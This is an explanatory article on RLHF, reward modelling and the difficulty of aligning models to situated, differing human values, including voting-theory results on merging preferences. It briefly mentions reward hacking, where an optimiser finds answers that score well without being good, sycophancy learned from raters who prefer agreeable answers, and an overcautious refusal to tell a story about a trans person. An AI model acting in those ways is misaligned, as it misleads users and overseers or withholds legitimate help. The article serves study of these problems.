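# Aligning language models to situated human values through human feedback: the practical challenges

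## How RLHF works and what a situated value is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. Annotators, whom the developer pays or recruits, compare answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts annotators would prefer. Researchers developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

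A good answer for one person can be a poor one for another, or for the same person on another day. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in the field for *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and wrote that it was unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective preferences and values efficiently and without bias.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model begins as a system that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model with no further training that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then continues with scraps of unrelated web pages. Developers therefore first train the model on sample questions and answers until it replies to a prompt (the text a user types) as an assistant would. RLHF usually starts from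 this model and has three steps.

The first step is to collect comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The prompts came mainly from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's website, and over 96% of the data was in English. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so annotators can produce many comparisons from a modest amount of reading.

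In the second step the developer fits a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The score of an answer is $r(x,y)$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the annotator picks each answer 50% of the time. If they differ by 1, the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Siththaranjan,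 Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain the assumption as an allowance for noise, since real people never follow one scale of value perfectly. The formula has no separate term for people who choose differently because they need different things.

Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues do it by minimising

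$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $y_w$ for the answer that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ for the one that lost, $D$ for the collection of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. $K$ is the number of answers in a ranking and $\binom{K}{2}$ the number of pairs it contains. The loss is small when the winner has much the higher score and grows quickly when the reward model backs the loser with confidence. In a test on separate groups of annotators, Ouyang and colleagues found that such models predicted the choices of the people they had trained on 72.4% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other about as often, 72.6% of the time.

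The third step is to optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No annotator takes part at this stage. The objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

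The symbol $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model it started from. The average is over prompts and the answers that the model in training gives. The first term is the score, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model has become ten times more likely to give some answer than it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a strong optimiser will find answers that score well without being good. Lambert describes a trade-off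 in which a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to increase the score. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF had lowered its results on some standard language tests.

Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained with this method, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of its untuned predecessor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

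Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF and uses the same kind of comparison, so anything the annotators' choices leave out is missing from DPO as well.

### Situated values

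Both formulas have terms for the prompt and the answer, but neither has a term for the person who asked. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argued that this person's circumstances are part of what a value means. They applied to values the idea that all knowledge comes from someone in a particular situation. That idea comes from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how gender and social position shape what people come to know.

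The paper defines a situation as having three parts: the user, the AI system and the surrounding context. The user's part includes their experiences and mood, the system's includes its tone and interface, and the context includes culture, friends and economic position. A situation is also specific to a point in time, because people's values change. A situated value is one whose concrete meaning, how it can be fulfilled and how much it weighs against other values all depend on the situation.

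Arzberger and colleagues illustrate each kind of variation with hate speech, starting with variation in interpretation. One group reads the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as discrimination and scapegoating, while another reads it as a legitimate expression of political frustration. Both groups may oppose hate speech equally strongly and still disagree about whether this sentence is an example of it.

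What a value requires in practice also depends on the situation. One speaker may attack somebody's ethnicity with a slur, while another says, in words that look harmless, that certain people do not belong in the community. A filter for offensive words would catch the first remark but miss the second. This example concerns ways of violating a value, and fairness better illustrates what upholding one requires. Suppose that fairness means doing the most for whoever is worst off. For a bank's loan system, that means making fewer loans to people who cannot repay and would fall into debt. In a hospital, it means giving priority to avoiding missed diagnoses, because they are so hard to put right.

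Finally, people rank values differently. Two moderators can agree that a remark is hateful and agree on how it causes harm, but still disagree about whether freedom of speech outweighs that harm.

Comparisons make these differences easy to confuse. Suppose two annotators both prefer an answer that leaves the sentence about immigrants in place. One does not consider the sentence hate speech, while the other does but cares more about free expression. The reward model receives the same label from both, even though they would disagree about many other sentences.

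Arzberger and colleagues also make the stronger claim that values take shape within situations, and that a concrete definition fixed in advance for everyone may be impossible in principle. Their examples show only that people and cases differ, so a developer who knew enough about the cases might still be able to write the differences down. They accept that people who share a culture or location often share values too, and they deny that every situation needs separate treatment. They also want an underlying moral theory and mention act utilitarianism as a candidate, but act utilitarianism itself ranks values in a way many people would reject. Even the weaker claim that people and cases differ is a problem for RLHF, because if the same words from two people can call for different answers, a score that depends only on the words will be wrong for one of them.

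### A request for help with stress

Arzberger and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which someone asks a language model for advice on dealing with stress and receives two answers, one with practical coping strategies and the other with sympathy and encouragement. The person is acutely stressed at that moment and wants emotional support, so they choose the sympathetic answer. The training process has no record of their state and treats the choice as a general preference for sympathy. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as this person's state, that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model.

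As an invented example of such a case, suppose sympathy wins 70% of the comparisons on this prompt because the person choosing was in acute distress in 70% of them. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the sympathetic answer a reward that is higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. In the exact solution to the third step's objective, the trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained model offers sympathy 70% of the time, regardless of who is asking. With $\beta = 0.1$ it offers sympathy more than 99.9% of the time, and the people who wanted practical steps almost never get them.

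A model doesn't always have to choose between sympathy and advice, since a single answer can offer both. Lambert gives the example of a reply to someone panicking about a presentation the next day, which first acknowledges that this sounds stressful and then suggests one quick practice run and some rest. A model can also ask users what they want, and when a user writes "please just listen", the prompt itself contains information about their state that can affect the reward model's score. These options narrow the problem but don't remove it, because a combined answer still has to put something first and be a certain length, and a clarifying question may itself burden a person in distress. The choice matters most for short prompts from people who don't explain themselves.

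### Three kinds of judgement

Evidence about what people want from a language model comes from three kinds of judgement, which differ in how close they are to real use. A stated judgement is what a person says in general about how a model should behave, such as telling a survey that an assistant should put practical help before comfort. An in-task rating is a judgement of a particular answer during annotation. A situated judgement is a person's judgement of an answer in the real situation where they use it, including its consequences. In the stress example, the person who asked would make this judgement after reading the answer and finding out whether it helped.

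An in-task rating is more specific than a survey answer because the annotator sees an actual request and actual answers. They may well discover that the practical answer they favour in principle reads as cold. But the rating still does not come from real use. In the hypothetical case above, the person rating the answers was at least the one under stress, whereas InstructGPT's annotators mostly read requests that other people had written. OpenAI asked them to infer as best they could what the user had wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator's reading could differ from the user's intention.

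Early in the project, OpenAI asked annotators to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answers. The annotators could see what an answer contained, but its effects depended on a situation they knew nothing about. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

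An in-task rating also depends on the instructions annotators receive. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness while training InstructGPT, but told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same answer could therefore rate well under one set of instructions and badly under the other, even if the annotators' own values stayed the same, because OpenAI had set the priorities.

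Situated judgements can still be wrong. A person in distress may welcome a comforting answer and regret a week later that it contained no advice, and an annotator with time to check the facts can catch an error that the user would miss. But the user can draw on their own state and on what happened after the answer. Arzberger and colleagues make a related distinction between design time, when developers build a model for users whose needs they can only anticipate, and use time, when people work with it. In the standard pipeline, annotation happens at design time.

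### Human preference data in current training

In 2022 RLHF was the central part of the recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, but it is now one of several parts. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides this later training into instruction tuning on sample answers, preference training by RLHF or methods such as DPO, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematical problem, and nobody has to express a preference. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relies heavily on such checks, but its final stage combines them with reward models trained on preferences. A program can't verify that a stressed person needed sympathy, so training a model to handle requests like that one depends on somebody's preferences or principles.

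The comparisons used in RLHF need not come from human annotators. In AI feedback, a language model makes them instead, often guided by written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic says the document plays "a crucial role in our training process". Such principles are stated judgements because the company settles them in general terms and ahead of time. When a model uses them to compare two answers, its output has the form of an in-task rating, though no person has looked at either answer.

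People are still part of the process. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company trains its models towards the values in the constitution and also engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company has since released version 5.2, and the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the new card's summary of model training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among both its text and its image material. It also lists synthetic data from other models, but does not specify how many of the preferences came from people.

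OpenAI is less specific. In 2025, it listed among GPT-5's training data information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and it used the same words for GPT-5.6 in 2026. The phrase would cover preference comparisons, but also sample answers or corrections.

According to Anthropic's disclosure, the company may also train on users' chats if they have agreed to it or sent feedback, for instance with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A click on one of those buttons is the closest thing in these documents to a situated judgement, since it comes from the person who asked, during real use. But a click records little. The person under stress can press thumbs-up on a kind reply within seconds, well before they know whether it helped.

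## Conceptual analysis of where RLHF loses the situation

Arzberger and colleagues argue that RLHF loses information about people's situations at every stage, from recruiting annotators to using the finished model. They reach this conclusion by working out what a training process would have to do if values are situated, then comparing that with what RLHF does.

### From situated knowledge to a checklist

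The argument starts from feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) criticised the idea that a scientist can see everything from nowhere, which she called the "god trick". She argued that every view comes from somewhere, and that only people who admit where they stand can answer for what they claim to see. Arzberger and colleagues also draw on Sandra Harding, a leading standpoint theorist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three claims that standpoint theorists share: knowledge is socially situated, marginalised groups are better placed to notice some things, and research on power should begin with their lives.

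A reward model fits Haraway's description of the god trick fairly well, because it gives each answer a single score with no indication of whose view the score represents.

Haraway was writing about knowledge, though, and applying her argument to values is a further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which frustrates a thief and reassures the owner. The two could agree on every fact about the lock. When people disagree about a fact, evidence may show that one of them is wrong, and more points of view make errors easier to catch. It is much less clear what could show that the thief or the owner is wrong. So a good reason to ask many people whether an answer is accurate isn't necessarily a good reason to ask them whether it is the right answer to give.

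Arzberger and colleagues turn their account of situated values into eight desiderata, which they apply to the stages of RLHF.

| Group | How far does the system... | Stages where they apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | include different people's interpretations, means and rankings of values? | Recruitment, rating task, reward model |
| Variation | record a person's situation along with their judgement? | Recruitment, rating task, use |
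| Variation | interpret feedback differently in different settings? | Reward model, use |
| Variation | vary its actions to serve a value? | Use |
| Variation | keep up as people's values change? | Use |
| Emergence | recognise values that nobody anticipated? | Rating task, use |
| Emergence | adjust to unforeseen changes in the situation? | Use |
| Expression | help people put their values into words? | Rating task |

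Three of the eight (varied actions, changing values and unforeseen changes) come up only during use, so a developer could not address them by improving annotation alone.

### Where the situation drops out

Critics of annotator recruitment usually ask whether annotators resemble users in traits such as age and nationality. Arzberger and colleagues add that annotators can match users on all such traits and still not be in similar situations. Two annotators of the same age from the same town will judge advice about debt differently if one has just lost a job.

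The rating task then discards annotators' reasons. In the earlier example, two annotators accepted the sentence about immigrants for different reasons, and a written explanation might have revealed the difference. Arzberger and colleagues cite research on crowd work in which asking for reasons also made the labels more reliable, because people had to think about them. But they also argue that people find their own values hard to articulate, so a written explanation may include only the reasons that were easy to express. Interviewers can learn more through laddering, which means repeatedly asking why something matters, but nobody can interview annotators at the scale of a training set. The standard loss function also has no term for an explanation, so a developer who collects reasons needs some other way to train on them.

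Quality control is a less obvious problem. Developers commonly plant "honeypot" questions whose answers they already know, or give the same item to several people and infer the truth from their combined answers. Both methods usually assume that there is one right answer. If a developer used the stress request as a honeypot, with practical advice as the correct choice, an annotator in distress would fail it by answering honestly. Recruitment can have a similar effect. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that OpenAI leaned towards rejecting annotator candidates for InstructGPT who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

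Arzberger and colleagues suggest comparing annotators only with similar annotators, which requires someone to define similarity first. Annotation still needs quality checks because some annotators click at random. Asking the same question twice would catch many of them, but on the situated view, an annotator may also change their answer because their situation has changed.

At the next stage, the reward model merges all the annotators' choices. Arzberger and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 63% to 77%, expect them to fall as annotators become more diverse, and conclude that a single reward model is the wrong kind of model for all of them. These rates are weak support for that conclusion, since they may also partly reflect annotators answering different questions, as Coyne suggests. Told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one annotator may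 apply what they take to be company policy, another the standards of their community, and a third their own opinion.

Even perfect annotation would be limited because it happens before the situations in which people will use the model. A developer can recruit people who have recently been under acute stress, but can't know what a particular user will need months later. People's values also change after training, and a model that nobody updates will still reflect the old ones.

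Conceptual work of this kind identifies possible failures but does not measure their size. The stress case is hypothetical, and Arzberger and colleagues did not test how often a missing reason or circumstance leads to a worse answer. If nine in ten users want the same reply whatever their mood, recording moods would change little.

### Three proposals and an open choice

Arzberger and colleagues propose replacing bare comparisons with situated annotation, in which people give their judgement together with the values and circumstances behind it. Annotators would do this while the system is being designed, and users would do it while using the system. The proposal includes games that draw out knowledge people find hard to state, and psychologists' classifications of everyday situations. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) reports that a related practice, reflexive annotating, encouraged workers to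 deliberate more slowly, take other perspectives and recognise the limits of what they knew. These changes in how people annotate may not lead to a better model, and slower work costs more.

Richer annotations are useless if training discards the added detail. The second proposal, expressive instruction, therefore concerns the reward model. Developers would train several reward functions for different values and different rankings of those values, in a form that outsiders could inspect. Each function would have fewer judgements to learn from, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that nobody fully understands how neural networks generalise to unfamiliar cases.

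Under the third proposal, reflexive adaptation, the model would keep adjusting to changing values and circumstances once people are using it. The paper leaves open whether developers should personalise answers. A medical chatbot could, for example, address a patient formally because that patient expects it. But personalisation can also trap people among views they already hold, as in the paper's example of a news feed that shows users only what fits their values.

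The alternative is what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks accept the same principles, each for their own reasons. Such a consensus may be impossible where views are entrenched, and a poorly run search for one can let those who already dominate the discussion decide the outcome.

The choice looks less stark when one considers who is affected. Whether a stressed person gets comfort or a plan is mostly that person's business, so society doesn't need to agree on it. An assistant that repeats claims about immigrants affects people outside the conversation, and a user's preference can't settle the matter for them. Many requests fall in between, so a developer would probably need both approaches and a rule for deciding which applies.

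### Three roles for an annotator

How serious these losses are depends on the annotators' role, which Arzberger and colleagues don't settle. Coyne distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the developer's own judgement, supply evidence, or exercise authority. In one example labelling task, eleven annotators read a model's answer that blames immigrants for all our problems. Seven mark it harmful and four do not.

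If annotators extend the developer's judgement, they stand in for staff who can't read everything themselves. The developer should then recruit people who are good at predicting what its staff would say, and test them on examples that staff have already labelled. Under this approach, disagreement is noise. Annotators are wrong when they depart from the developer's view, and the developer may overrule all eleven annotators.

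Annotators can supply evidence about a question of fact, such as whether an answer would do harm. The developer should then look for people who are in a position to know, and Coyne points to standpoint theory for the idea that often only those affected can foresee a harm. If annotators disagree about a fact, somebody is mistaken. Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting, shows when a majority can be trusted. If each of the eleven annotators independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because few of them have ever been the target of such talk, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding more annotators of the same kind would lower that figure.

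The developer may instead want to know what the community thinks. Recruitment should then work like an opinion poll, and training should preserve the split in responses. Because only 64% called the answer harmful, a single label of "harmful" would misreport the community's views.

Under the authority model, the annotators decide the matter. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose standing comes from being a random or representative sample of the population and from the developer's agreement to be bound by the result. A suitable question for them would be whether the assistant should be able to produce such an answer at all. The four who said there was no harm were outvoted rather than mistaken. Majority rule is the usual way to settle such a split, but immigrants might lose every vote of this kind, and Coyne allows that some groups' votes may need extra weight.

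Arzberger and colleagues' critique makes an assumption about which of these roles annotators play. Coyne observes that if annotators merely extend the developer's judgement, complaints that they are unrepresentative are misplaced. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT to its own researchers' preferences. People can object to that aim, but recruiting unrepresentative annotators doesn't conflict with it. The call to record annotators' circumstances makes most sense when they supply evidence, since people in distress know something about their own state that nobody else does. It makes less sense when annotators act as voters, who don't owe anyone an explanation for their choices.

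Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and matching each to a role. Whether a stated drug dose is correct requires evidence about facts, whether a word is offensive requires evidence about the community, and how an assistant should handle political controversy requires authority. Choices of tone can mostly stay with the company. In the task above, the single label "harmful" would become at least three questions for three groups of people. If their answers conflict, somebody has to decide how to weigh them, and Coyne concedes that this decision also belongs to one of the three roles. Coyne also calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators' judgements. Without them, the harm done by confusing the roles remains a guess.

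### Helpful, honest and harmless

"Harmful" is an especially awkward label because harmlessness is one of the field's standard goals. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as the goals for an assistant, partly because the words are simple and memorable. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) argues that each word covers several things.

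When annotators compare answers for harmlessness, they choose the less harmful one, which may still be harmful. They also judge examples out of context, whereas many harms depend on where and how people use a system. Caution has drawbacks too. For example, a model that refuses to tell a story about a trans person may suggest that something is wrong with the subject.

Helpfulness often comes to mean doing what the user asked, though real help can mean questioning the request. Helpfulness can also become sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues admit that the effect of sycophancy caused by RLHF is hard to quantify in specific cases.

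Their treatment of honesty is less convincing. They argue that a model cannot report its confidence honestly because it cannot introspect. But the original goal included calibration: a model claiming 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Anyone can test that by counting right and wrong answers. Their better point is that training for honesty can make a model sound less certain, which helps only if it expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong.

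The vagueness was partly deliberate. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne takes this as a sign that the researchers treated the annotators' judgments as evidence and trusted the wisdom of the crowd. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues see it as a refusal to set ethical standards. Both readings can be correct, but the annotators' combined judgment is hard to trust if they understood the terms differently.

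As a remedy, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues favour smaller models with limited purposes, and safety assessments that include the institutions around them. Building a model for one hospital ward would settle part of the situation in advance, since its developers would know roughly who would be asking and why, though not whether a particular patient would want reassurance or facts on a given night.

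### Which circumstances to record

Arzberger and colleagues say that a situation contains a "near infinite" number of factors. If so, nobody can record them all. Even twenty yes-or-no facts about a user allow more than a million combinations, far more than the 33,000 or so prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

They reply that situations share features such as age, gender, ethnicity, culture and location. That doesn't show which features to record, and the ones they name are mostly the demographic categories they criticise others for relying on. None of these features would reveal that the person asking about stress was in acute distress.

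Social scientists routinely face this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most human affairs have too many causes for any one model, so researchers choose which causes to study according to their interests. For example, conservatives who study women's poverty are more likely to look at divorce, while feminists are more likely to look at exclusion from better-paid jobs. Having to select is therefore no reason to give up, but the selection is influenced by the values of whoever makes it.

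Arzberger and colleagues mention in passing a more promising tool, namely systems that look for the questions whose answers would most change a judgement. This suggests that a circumstance $z$ is worth recording for a request $x$ if knowing it noticeably changes the probability of the choice, so that $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z)$ differs from $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. In the invented stress example, sympathy won 70% of comparisons overall, but 100% among people in distress and none among the rest, so distress is clearly worth recording. Knowing whether the person is left-handed would presumably leave the figure at 70%, so it isn't worth recording.

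The test makes the objection manageable but does not resolve it. It works only for circumstances that somebody thought to ask about, and users may prefer to keep those that pass private. In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) want diverse panels to write annotators' instructions because any one group's imagination is limited. The same reasoning applies to the list of circumstances.

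### Norms that hold everywhere

Haraway rejected the view that if the meaning and weight of a value depend on the situation, nothing is always wrong. She called relativism a god trick too, the "mirror twin" of the claim to a single view of everything, because someone who declares all positions equal also avoids answering for their own. But her alternative is a way of criticising claims to knowledge, and it provides no list of norms.

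Arzberger and colleagues say that situated values still rest on a normative basis, and they give act utilitarianism as an example. Such a basis is compatible with two of their three kinds of variation. The bank and the hospital can share one principle of fairness, and people who disagree about a remark can all condemn hate speech. Variation in ranking is harder to accommodate, because if any value can give way to any other in some situation, any prohibition could be overridden.

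Act utilitarianism would settle every ranking by what produces the greatest happiness, but the theory of situated values was supposed to take people's own rankings seriously. So the reply allows for universal norms but doesn't specify which values are exempt from reordering, and a developer would need to know that.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt would keep racist and sexist values out of annotators' instructions, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimum because many countries already accept it, at least in law. Arzberger and colleagues cite critics who consider human rights a Western idea. Such a minimum would still rule out some answers for every user, but it would not decide every case. The Declaration guarantees both freedom of expression and protection against incitement to discrimination, and people who accept both can still disagree about the sentence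 on immigrants.

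## Mathematical results on merging the preferences of people who differ

Arzberger and colleagues argued, mostly from examples, that a single reward model is unsuitable for people who differ. Other researchers have proved results about the merging step alone: what a reward model learns from such people's choices, and how much worse the answers it scores highest can be than the best available.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

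Siththaranjan and colleagues represent hidden context as a single variable, $z$. It can stand for who the annotator is, their mood, how they understood the instructions, or a lapse of attention. The benefit of an answer $a$ is then $u(a,z)$. Given $z$, nothing about the choice is random, because the annotator picks the answer with the higher benefit and tosses a coin if the two are equal. Since the reward model doesn't see $z$, the most it can learn about two answers is how often each one wins across all the values of $z$:

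$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

A 70–30 split could come from one undecided population or from two groups who are certain and disagree. The data look the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the others. With $m$ answers, it is

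$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes a fixed list of answers, unlimited comparisons, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives similar answers.

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, no small change to any score reduces the loss. Setting the derivative for answer $a$ to zero gives

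$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ when $a$ is compared once with every other answer, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets on average. Adding one half to both sides, as if $a$ had also been compared with itself, turns the left side into $S(r(a))$, where $S(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ runs over all the answers. $S$ is the same function for every answer and increases with $t$, so the answer with more wins must have the higher score.

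### Calm and distressed raters

This example applies invented figures to the earlier request for help with stress. In 80% of comparisons, the rater is calm and gains 1 from practical advice and nothing from sympathy. In the other 20%, the rater is distressed and gains 10 from sympathy and nothing from advice. The average benefit is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for advice and $0.2 \times 10 = 2.0$ for sympathy.

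Advice still wins 80% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher than sympathy's by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, the trained model gives advice nearly every time, for an average benefit of about 0.8. Always giving sympathy would average 2.0, and a model that knew the person's state could average 2.8. The fitted reward would be the same if sympathy were worth 1 or 1,000 to a distressed person instead of 10.

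Recording who each rater is would not necessarily help. Suppose every rater is calm on four days out of five. Each person's choices would then favor advice 80% of the time, and a separate reward model for each person would make the same mistake as one model for everyone. The developer would need to know the rater's state when they made each choice.

Some hidden context, such as family income, is more stable. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its customers, most of whom come from better-off families. These customers would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps most customers slightly but deprives the poorer ones of information they badly need. Recording family income would reveal most of the problem here.

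Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reveal whether an answer helps or harms people on average. Suppose half of one population gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, so it does good on average. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it does harm on average. Against an alternative that leaves everyone at zero, the answer wins exactly half its comparisons in both populations, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two.

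Hidden context is not always harmful. If it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer independently, the Borda order matches the order of average benefit, under mild conditions on the noise. With enough data, ordinary carelessness may therefore have little effect on the order. Distress does not meet this condition, because it raises the benefit of one particular kind of answer.

Average benefit is also a debatable target. Measuring it requires a common scale for different people's gains, and maximizing it gives the most influence to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a few people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count limits these people's influence, for better or worse, because an answer's score depends only on how many other answers it beats.

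### A third answer that changes the winner

Suppose now that the request has three answers. Answer A gives practical steps, B gives steps with a few kind words, and C gives only sympathy. Sixty percent of the raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steps) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (both) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
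| C (sympathy) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to B, yet B has the higher Borda count. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 above that for A, which predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually loses 60% of the time. This error occurs because no single set of scores can match all three results at once. If the developer removes C, only the contest between A and B is left, and A wins.

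*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example, in which three out of five people like blue best but Borda count picks red, and treats the result as counterintuitive. But B is arguably the better answer here, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. Those raters also put C above A, which is rough evidence of how strongly they feel, since they would rather have no practical help than steps without kindness.

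The winner depends on C, an answer that hardly anyone wants, and this is harder to defend. Whoever chooses which answers raters compare can change the result, even by accident, without changing anyone's opinion.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) partly explains why RLHF works as well as it does despite results like these. Its result, as summarised in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), is that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. However, the majority for each pair is then just the one evaluator who happened to receive it.

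### Incentives to misreport

Raters who understand Borda count can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. In the example above, 60 of every 100 raters want A to win and honestly rank B second. If 25 of them rank B last instead, B's count falls from 0.7 to 0.575, and A wins with an unchanged 0.6.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a different training method could remove annotators' incentive to misreport their preferences. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. They examined two methods designed for diverse preferences, one that maximises average benefit and one that maximises the benefit of the worst-off annotator, and found that neither is strategyproof. With the first, one dishonest annotator can make the result almost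 arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody really cares about.

Requiring a rule to be strategyproof, so that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, also limits what it can achieve. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory shows that such a rule must either follow one fixed voter every time or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that with $k$ annotators, a strategyproof rule can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit.

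One compromise is to fit a separate reward function for each annotator, take the median of each parameter, and optimise against a cautious estimate of the result. One person's exaggeration barely moves a median. Under extra assumptions, including that every annotator's comparisons cover the possible answers well, annotators have only a small incentive to misreport, and it shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons.

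A contractor with a daily quota probably has little interest in manipulating the merging rule. Volunteers rating answers about immigration might have more, and so might annotators in what Coyne calls the authority role, because their votes are supposed to decide what the model does. The temptation is greater in a small pool, where each person has more influence.

### A range of scores for each answer

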